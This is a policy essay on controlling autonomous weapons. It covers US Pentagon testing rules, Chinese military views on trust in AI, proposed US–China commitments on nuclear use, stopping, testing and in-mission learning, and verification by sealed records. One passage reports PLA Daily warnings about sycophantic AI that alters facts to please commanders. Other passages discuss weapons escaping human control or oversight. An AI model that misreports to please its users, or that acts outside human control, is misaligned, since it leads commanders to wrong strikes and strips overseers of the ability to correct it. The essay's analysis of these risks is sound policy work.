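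In developmental tests, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational tests, military crews use the drone in conditions close to combat. The directive calls for confidence that the drone will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers have to jam it, show it decoys and try to hack it.

Rare errors are very hard to rule out this way. To be 95 percent confident that the drone picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a single error, and the result would hold only for the conditions they had tested. Few programs could afford that many live trials, so testers rely heavily on simulation. The directive gives no figure. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds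 for risk and reliability. The Pentagon accepts some risk of wrong attacks, since only never firing would eliminate it, and the directive defines minimizing failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

The drone also has to know where it is to obey the directive's limits on time and area. If an enemy feeds it false satellite signals, it could fly 20 kilometers outside its area while its computer still shows it inside. The directive lists such spoofing among the causes of failure that designers must allow for.

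Jamming and lost communications are on the same list. The directive has no separate rule for a weapon that loses its link, but its rule on time and area covers part of the problem. A drone that can't stay within those limits must stop or get instructions from its operator, so without a link it must stop. While it is still within the limits, it may keep hunting for targets with nobody able to reach it, if the Pentagon has approved it to work that way.

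The controls must show operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take by itself. They must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display might have saved the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003, because it could have shown the officer in charge that the batteries were still in automatic mode.

Testing continues after the first drones enter service. Forces collect data on how the weapon behaves and test later changes to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive emphasizes a weapon's operating states, such as transit, search, attack and return, and the transitions between them. For example, a software update might let a drone go on searching after losing its link, when the original could only return home. The update changes which state may follow which without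 adding a new one, and under the directive such a change may require a new operational test of the whole system. A change in the surroundings can require new tests too. If fishing boats start using a patch of ocean that used to be empty, the old results no longer cover the conditions the drone will meet.

### What Chinese officers and engineers write about trust

China's 2021 position paper also asks countries to make military AI more reliable, but it doesn't set out any tests. Much of the public evidence on how the PLA sees the problem comes from articles by Chinese officers, engineers and academics. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA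 wrote 20 of these, researchers and engineers in the defense industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The remaining 11 were by other authors or gave no affiliation.

Many of these writers don't trust the systems their military wants. They describe AI as hard to explain, unreliable and easy to deceive. They fear that people could lose control of it and that a crisis could then escalate, or that autonomous weapons could hit civilians and friendly troops. Some argue that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet in war, and that trials cost too much and can be dangerous. Others complain that China lacks standards for testing AI weapons. They recommend testing each component alone and then the whole system, since a drone that works well by itself may not work well in a swarm.

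Realistic testing is a particular problem for China, which hasn't fought a war in more than four decades. Some authors doubt that data from exercises can prepare a weapon for combat, because exercises lack its scale and intensity. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy report that the military still keeps some data on paper. Authors also disagree about what to do when communications fail. Some want sturdier networks, while others want more autonomy so that weapons depend less on communications. More autonomy would keep a drone working under jamming but give people less chance to stop it.

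Bresnick searched for AI together with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and the last two subjects attract people who worry about war. Bresnick also treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacks it, because open criticism can damage a Chinese author's career. The study is therefore good evidence that informed Chinese writers have these doubts, but not of how widespread the doubts are, and Bresnick doesn't claim that they influence the PLA.

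A later study found much less concern about losing control. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025 for RAND, an American research organization. Chinese researchers were still struggling with scarce data, hacking and AI that makes things up. Some worried that AI makes errors so unlike human ones that its users wouldn't think to look for them. But the review found little about uncontrolled AI or escalation.

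Most of the 16 journals in the RAND study are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an essay on escalation would be out of place in them. The absence of such essays therefore doesn't show that the PLA had stopped worrying about escalation by 2024. Wang and colleagues say they can't tell whether it reflects a lack of interest, secrecy or a habit of leaving the subject to civilians.

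PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, is a better guide to what the PLA will say in public. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number stating that a human commander keeps the final decision or responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But the number mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share of these articles with this message grew only from about 5 to about 6 percent.

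Lim points out that the newspaper publishes nothing without authorization. The counts therefore show what the PLA is willing to commit to in print, not what its officers believe. The articles also aren't orders, and an engineer couldn't use them to decide whether a drone had passed its tests.

Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that PLA Daily has also warned about AI sycophancy. Sycophantic systems alter the facts to suit their users' biases. This is a problem if reliability is defined as doing what the commander expects. If a commander hoped that a valley was empty of civilians and the system wrongly reported that it was, the system would meet the commander's expectations until the strike revealed the error.

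Testing also depends on honest reporting. By August 2026, purges had left only two of the seven members of the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the PLA. Lim argues that frightened officers will pass upward only what Xi wants to hear, and that AI trained on their reports will learn from false data. The commission's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, warn against "fabricated training results". Lim thinks targeting systems are less exposed to this problem because they learn mostly from sensors. But someone still has to report when a targeting system fails its trial, and officers who have seen their superiors purged have a strong reason not to.

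None of this writing shows which tests a Chinese weapon must pass before it enters service. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, concludes that outsiders can't even measure accurately how far the PLA has built AI into its forces.

### Why a reliable weapon may get more freedom

People can't control a weapon that behaves erratically, because they can't foresee what it will do or rely on a stop command to work. Any serious version of human control therefore requires reliability, but a military can have reliable weapons without much human control over them.

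CISS, a security research center at China's Tsinghua University, says that people have lost control of an AI system if it doesn't follow the objectives they intended, or if they can't effectively oversee it and intervene. Reliability tests mainly guard against the first failure. The Navy's drone could always find the class of warship its commander chose and still sink one an hour after a cease-fire because nobody could reach the drone.

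A good test record also gives commanders a reason to supervise less. Suppose an early version of the drone picks a wrong target once in 100 attacks, so the Navy has an officer approve each one. After engineers cut the error rate to once in 1,000, the Navy removes the officer and goes from 100 attacks a year to 2,000. The drone would then pick about two wrong targets a year instead of one, and no officer would have a chance to catch them.

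The Navy's choice wouldn't necessarily be wrong. Each attack would be ten times less likely to go astray, and the United States has argued since 2018 that less human involvement is sometimes better. The danger is in situations the tests left out, such as an encounter with a hospital ship painted in an unfamiliar way. The drone's record doesn't show how it would perform in those situations, which are where the officer's judgment would have been most useful.

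An officer who stays involved may still become inattentive. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, observes that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. People also exercise their authority earlier, when they design, program and authorize the system, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what it does.

China also has a political reason to trust machines. In a separate analysis of Chinese military writing, RAND (2026) found that some PLA researchers want to let lower levels of command make more decisions, because battlefield data will place growing demands on human decision-makers. This approach, called mission command, conflicts with Beijing's preference for centralized political control. A machine that carries out orders from the center could look safer to Party leaders than a junior officer who uses initiative. The machine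 would be under human control in the sense that it followed orders from Beijing, but it could also replace the person close enough to the target to notice a school beside it.

Some evidence supports this worry. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found that the PLA sees AI decision aids partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Lim, however, found almost no support in PLA Daily for letting AI take over a commander's authority. The newspaper argues that only a human can bear responsibility for war. The PLA thus says it opposes replacing commanders, though its leaders may be buying systems that do part of a commander's job.

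### The pressure for speed

Both militaries also want to act faster than the enemy, which leaves less time for testing before a war and for human decisions during one.

The PLA calls the kind of war it expects "intelligentized" warfare. Chinese strategists describe three overlapping stages of modernization: mechanization, which brings modern machines; informatization, which links them through networks and data; and intelligentization, in which AI handles the data and automates more of the fighting. Iida (2022) explains in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* that PLA writers expect AI and human officers to make command decisions together. According to The Washington Times (2026), a PLA newspaper article called the future form of air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized". But Bresnick noted in 2024 that the PLA had not released official guidance on its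 concepts for intelligentized warfare, so individual articles may not reflect doctrine.

PLA authors in these articles consistently want AI to speed up the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Wang and colleagues quote two authors from an air defense brigade who imagine software that assigns targets to weapons and completes the kill chain autonomously. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) surveys all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily published in 2023. Some predicted that AI would first improve commanders' decisions, then draft whole operational plans and eventually dominate decisions on the battlefield. Others warned that AI could get out of control and kill innocent people, and proposed keeping a human in the loop as one remedy.

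These goals are hard to combine. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one operator can control more than 200 drones, according to Wang and colleagues. If 200 drones each found a target in the same ten minutes, the operator would have an average of three seconds per target. An article on China-US Focus warns that such speed could turn an isolated incident into a military confrontation.

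The PLA is also buying AI quickly. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 of its AI-related procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, and many of those they reviewed set deadlines of only three to six months. Most of the requests were small and none was for a major weapon system, so they don't show that the PLA cuts corners when it tests weapons. There is better evidence that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions in combat than that AI has done so. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of the idea, with no evidence of concrete results.

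In the United States, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The Pentagon aims to have it working by 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt". An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, which will link soldiers with companies in fast cycles of adaptation and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. The team's memo of 30 November, which Vincent later obtained, defines the command's mission in terms of speed, scale and cost. The mission statement doesn't mention testing or human judgment, though such statements are usually too short to cover everything.

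The directive will apply to the new command unless the Pentagon's pending rewrite changes that. The military services, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command are responsible for most testing, while other combatant commands must use weapons in the way others have tested and approved. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" and to "fuse procurement with operations". The same organization could then buy a drone, adapt it and send it into battle.

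This could make the drones more reliable, because a command that both buys them and fights with them would hear about faults much sooner than the Patriot's developers did. But the people who need the drones next week would also help decide whether they were ready.

Frequent updates would make this conflict worse. If a unit changes its drones' software every two weeks and a full retest takes six weeks, the unit will have installed three newer versions by the time the results arrive. The directive partly addresses this by calling for automated testing and simulation "whenever feasible". Where those tools aren't good enough, the command will have to slow its updates or accept lighter tests, which the directive leaves room for by requiring only "appropriate and tailored" testing of each new operating state.

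## Joint commitments the shared wording could support

A joint text more precise than the Lima and Shenzhen statements would have to name a weapon, a human act and a moment, and let each government notice when the other broke its word. Neither government has proposed the four promises below, but officials could assemble much of their wording from phrases they already use:

1. **Nuclear use.** Only a human will decide to use a nuclear weapon, and trained officers will first check any computer's warning or advice against an independent source.
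2. **Stopping.** An operator will be able to stop every autonomous weapon at any time. A weapon that loses contact with its operator will stop attacking by itself.
3. **Testing.** Each side will test and legally review every autonomous weapon before fielding it, and will describe its process to the other.
4. **Learning.** No weapon will change its own targeting rules during a mission.

Each government's documents contain wording that supports these promises and wording that gets in their way.

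| Promise | US wording for it | US wording against it | Chinese wording for it | Chinese wording against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" a president's decision | The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the American readout of Lima | Human control is for "relevant weapon systems" |
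| Stopping | Weapons that can't keep to their limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" | Autonomous weapons attack "without further intervention by an operator" | "Human suspension at any time" | Only "efforts must be made" |
| Testing | "Rigorous" verification and "realistic" tests | Waivers of senior review for "urgent military need" | "Enhancing capacities for the assessment, management and control of AI security" | Countries "should decide on their own specific measures" |
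| Learning | Tests must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" | Algorithms must be open to being "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" | "Evolution" is a mark of unacceptable weapons | The ban needs "all of the five characteristics" |

### Nuclear decisions and the software behind them

Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and reports 200 incoming missiles. A leader who orders a counterattack after reading only that report has kept the Lima promise. Under the draft, an officer would first have to confirm the attack from data the program had not processed, such as the raw signal from one radar. Launching without that check would be a breach, and so would letting the program launch by itself. A three-minute check would be feasible when a missile needs half an hour to arrive, but harder to accept if a submarine fired from close by and left only ten minutes.

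Some experts on both sides support the idea. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on military AI since 2019. By April 2024, its members had agreed that humans must control and be responsible for the "final decision" to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Like the Lima sentence, this wording does not cover the warning and advice that come before the decision.

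Colin Kahl, who led the American team and once headed the Pentagon's policy office, suggests a different extension in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Each side would promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications. In the same exchange, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, wants people either in or on the loop in nuclear command and control. "On the loop" would be too weak for the launch itself, because it could mean a machine fires unless someone stops it.

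Neither government would let the other inspect its warning network, so a breach might stay hidden until it was too late. But a leader who launches on a false alarm invites a real attack in return, so both governments have a strong reason to keep this promise even if nobody is checking.

### Weapons that lose contact

The promise about stopping would require the biggest changes from both militaries. The Pentagon could no longer let a drone that has lost contact keep hunting for targets within its set limits, and China, which now promises only "efforts," would have to give a guarantee.

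If the promise covered only what the Pentagon calls autonomous weapons, it would exempt homing missiles aimed at a target an operator had picked. The United States could then keep most of its missiles that operators cannot recall after launch. It would have to give up weapons like the Harpy, which search for their own targets, unless it fitted them with a radio link and an automatic stop.

"Stop attacking by itself" also needs a time limit. Without one, a government could claim that a drone that attacked an hour after losing its link had been about to stop. If the limit were 60 seconds, any later attack would be a breach, and the drone's own records could show it. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour could still cover another 1.7 kilometers within that limit.

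Because jamming would disable these drones, a commander would object that a side that kept its word would lose to one that didn't. This objection is serious in war but much weaker in peacetime, the setting for which Kahl proposes a pledge. Under the pledge, a human would have to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when one side's ships shadow the other's. An uncrewed patrol boat that fired on a coast guard ship without an operator's order would breach the pledge, even if the boat had lost its radio link.

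Kahl's pledge is stricter than the draft about what the human must do, because the power to stop a shot wouldn't satisfy it. Taken literally, it would also forbid a warship's gun from firing automatically at an incoming missile, so the two navies would probably want an exception for that. They would have to agree on when peacetime ends, because in a crisis over Taiwan, one side might think it already had.

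### Tests, reviews and what to tell the other side

Both countries already accept a duty to review weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires tests and legal reviews, and the United States promised rigorous testing in the 2023 Political Declaration, which China has not joined. The First Additional Protocol requires China to review new weapons, as Gerald Mako points out for the Lieber Institute, though China reveals very little about how it does this.

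The new element is a description of how each side tests its systems. Kahl suggests that the two sides exchange their testing principles and documented processes, but not their code. This is the only promise whose breach a foreign official could detect without an inspection, because the official would know if no description had arrived. A false or empty description would be harder to detect.

The exchange would at first tell Washington more than Beijing, because the Pentagon already publishes its directive, while Washington might be seeing Chinese rules for the first time. Beijing could reasonably ask for something extra, such as the number of waivers the Deputy Secretary has granted. Neither side would hand over failure rates, because they would help an enemy work out how to defeat the weapon.

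The other side wouldn't learn much from a label such as "semi-autonomous" either. In the Lieber Institute article on why binding limits will remain elusive, Brian Cox proposes classifying weapons by their purpose, what they can do autonomously in each mode, how much the autonomy contributes, and how engineers programmed it. Entries with these details would show a foreign reader that a gun has an automatic mode, even if its crew rarely uses it.

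The word "fielding" also needs care. The Department of Defense defines it as putting a weapon into operational use. The definition includes prototypes but excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments". A government could therefore send an untested drone to a war zone and call the mission an experiment. A breach would be easier to identify if the promise applied to any use of force outside a test range.

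A bad result would not prove a breach. Cox explains that the law judges an attack by what the people involved expected, given the information they had at the time. A drone could pass honest tests and a proper review and still kill civilians in a situation nobody foresaw.

### Learning during a mission

The two militaries would probably give up the least by making this promise, because neither has an obvious use for a drone that rewrites its own list of targets. Like a similar rule in the Geneva draft of December 2025, it would apply regardless of what anyone expected the weapon to learn.

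The American demand for rapid reprogramming is compatible with this promise as long as people do the reprogramming between missions. Engineers could retrain a drone's software overnight on the day's video and install the new version in the morning. Skipping the tests would break the separate promise on testing.

If a drone sent to destroy tanks attacked a fuel truck, the attack would violate the commitment if the drone had learned on its own during the flight to treat fuel trucks as targets, but not if it had mistaken the truck for a tank, which would be an ordinary error. The two attacks would look the same from the ground, and only examining the software would reveal the difference.

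### What an inspector can't see

Arms inspectors have had to distinguish lookalike weapons before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

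A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may have no measurable physical difference. Kallenborn notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that lethal autonomy might be just a setting on a drone that people otherwise fly by remote control. Inspectors could in principle read the software. But in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, expects armed forces to reject this as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could upload different software after the inspectors left.

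Verifying human control requires more than inspecting software. An inspector might find a button for approving each strike but not learn whether operators get twenty seconds or ten minutes to use it, or what they are ordered to do when the link fails. Sun writes that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems amounts to formal approval or symbolic oversight, and that governments must be able to demonstrate real control.

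Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, and the following decade produced none. They consider unverified agreements fragile because nothing slows their collapse once trust declines. An unverified US–China promise would be normal, but neither side should rely on it much.

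### Sealed records and other partial checks

If nobody can confirm in advance that a drone will wait for a human, investigators might still find out afterwards whether it did. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, were early advocates of compliance measures for a treaty on these weapons, and Altmann has since described their method in detail:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
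2. Computers turn each record into a hash code, a short string that would change if anyone altered even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The control station immediately sends its code to the weapon, which stores it. This helps to show that the two were in contact when the weapon fired.
4. An international body regularly collects the codes, while each military keeps its own records.
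5. Months later, the body asks for the full records of some attacks and computes their codes again. If the codes match, nobody has changed the records since.

The method protects secrets while they matter, and Altmann expects it to cost very little compared with the weapons. But the method can't reveal an attack that a military never recorded. To detect such an attack, the body would need outside clues, such as a reaction too fast for a human, or 50 groups of drones maneuvering independently when the unit has five operators.

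An authentic record could also show that a human approved a strike without showing that they exercised much judgment. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found a likely cause was old data that still classified the school as a military compound. A sealed record of such a strike could prove that somebody authorized it, but not that anyone had questioned the data.

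Altmann designed the scheme for a treaty requiring human control of every attack, which the United States doesn't accept, but it could be adapted to narrower promises. For the promise on stopping, the drone would record when it lost contact and when it last attacked. For the promise on learning, its computer would produce a code from the targeting software before and after each mission, and the two codes should match. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would have to transmit its last code first, which jamming would prevent.

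Washington and Beijing could start with a step short of a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes as a confidence-building measure. If an American drone boat fired on a Chinese ship by mistake, the Pentagon could later release its record, and the intermediary could use the codes to confirm that no one had altered it. The channel for AI incidents announced in September would be more useful if messages sent through it included evidence.

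Wreckage can also help show whether a drone operated autonomously. Kallenborn explains that a drone with no means of receiving commands probably did, while one without a specialized AI chip probably did not. But advanced military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and two countries at peace seldom recover each other's weapons.

Other measures would show less but might be easier to accept. An operator could stop a drone in flight while foreign officers watched, which would prove that the stop command worked on that drone on that day. Kahl proposes that each side notify the other of exercises with drone swarms and share the safety lessons afterwards. Sun suggests logs that sort errors, such as a drone misidentifying a target, by type and effect.

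*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with precedents that let governments close its gaps once they have the political will. The advice is about AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips, which are much easier to find than a program on a drone. It still makes sense for weapons, because two militaries that have exchanged test procedures for five years would have people who know whom to call and what to ask.

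### Two glossaries instead of one

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also addressed vocabulary directly. In Munich in February 2024, the two teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They chose to compare their governments' definitions rather than look for shared ones. This produced two parallel lists, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

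The experts agreed on which terms to define but did not jointly adopt any definitions. The work continued in the same way in February 2025, when the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risks and each side wrote its own definitions for nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Neither list is official policy, although the Chinese working group included two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

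| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned system | A machine with no operator aboard that can exert power to perform missions | Almost the same words |
| Autonomous weapon system | The directive's definition | Passages from China's 2022 paper on how to regulate such weapons |
| Meaningful human control | Informed decisions, enough information to act lawfully, a tested weapon and trained operators | Not an official military term; humans confirm critical points, including before a strike |
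| Controllability | Ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | Human judgment at every stage, so that people can supervise, suspend or terminate the system |
| Loss of control | Humans can't direct or oversee the system | The system doesn't follow intended objectives, or humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Transparency | How much information about the system is available to people | People can understand the system, but without harm to national interests |

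The Chinese entry on meaningful human control is stricter than the American one, the reverse of what one might expect. The Americans use the three components from Horowitz and Scharre, which allow a commander to decide at launch. The Chinese experts expect people to verify the target and confirm the strike, which is stricter than anything in China's official papers. A drone that searches a valley by itself could satisfy the American entry but not the Chinese one.

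The Chinese experts use "human judgment" when discussing controllability, although China's diplomats called this American term vague in 2016. The American list has an entry for the term, but it only quotes the directive's core sentence. The two countries' experts are therefore closer in wording than their diplomats, but nobody has defined "human judgment".

The difference between the entries on loss of control could matter after an accident. If a drone attacked farm trucks because they had camouflage nets, while its operator watched and could have stopped it, the drone would be out of control by the Chinese definition but not by the American one. If the two governments promised to report every loss of control, China might expect a call about such an attack when the Pentagon saw no reason to make one.

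In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the Chinese legal scholar Li Qiang also borrows two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and helps plan or coordinate its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. If these tests were applied to weapons, a commander who planned a drone's mission would meet the first, but would meet the second only by ordering the strike itself. Negotiators could use this distinction to ask each other which kind of control they mean.

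Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who worked on the glossary, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the discussion of meaningful human control was meant to show how each side's technology, security culture and view of risk shape its understanding. The discussion can help negotiators learn in advance where the two sides will interpret a shared phrase differently, but it doesn't provide wording for the two governments to sign.

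An official AI glossary would have a precedent in nuclear security. American and Chinese scientists compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, and the National Academies credit it with leading to an official one. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the P5) set up a working group in 2011, and China coordinated work on the first edition, published in 2015, according to the P5's *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022). At that pace, an official AI glossary started now would appear in about 2030, after the Geneva experts' mandate has ended.

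### When vague words help and when they don't

That delay is one of the best arguments for starting with vague wording. *Meaningful Human Control* (2022), a paper for a European network of disarmament researchers, describes how debates over terms stalled the Geneva talks. By contrast, the members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue agreed that AI weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" without settling what was appropriate or which of the two nouns applied. Seven months after the dialogue's members published their view on nuclear decisions, the presidents endorsed a very similar one in Lima. Vague wording also lets officials adjust a rule as the technology changes.

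A vague joint promise of "human control" could let each side claim to comply while doing as it likes. If a Chinese drone sank a boat after losing contact, Beijing could answer that a commander had chosen the area and the targets, and the Pentagon could later give the same answer about its own drone. Lu Chuanying, another Chinese member of the dialogue, sees this pattern in cyberspace, where states spent years on norms of responsible behavior but ended up accusing each other of breaking them because compliance was hard to verify. A vague promise could therefore leave the two sides more suspicious than they were without one.

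The first US–Soviet agreement to limit offensive nuclear arms, signed in May 1972, shows both effects. It froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles and barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. It did not define "heavy", because the Soviet delegation refused to agree on a definition. The Americans issued their own statement, which defined a heavy missile as one significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service.

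A few years later the Soviet Union began replacing old light missiles with the much larger SS-19. American critics accused Moscow of cheating. The Soviet government replied that it had never accepted the American definition, and legally it was right. The two sides defined the term in their next treaty, in 1979, and allowed the SS-19 by setting the boundary at its weight, since it was the heaviest light missile either side had deployed.

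The vague term "heavy" had still made the 1972 agreement possible, and the freeze on launchers was worth having. The problem was that the term decided what counted as a breach. "Human control" could do less harm in the opening lines of a US–China text, as a statement of what both governments want. Before signing, they should define the terms that decide whether a drone has broken the rules, such as loss of contact, fielding and targeting rules. A limit of 60 seconds without contact will be much easier to negotiate before either navy has bought a thousand drones that need to operate without contact for five minutes.
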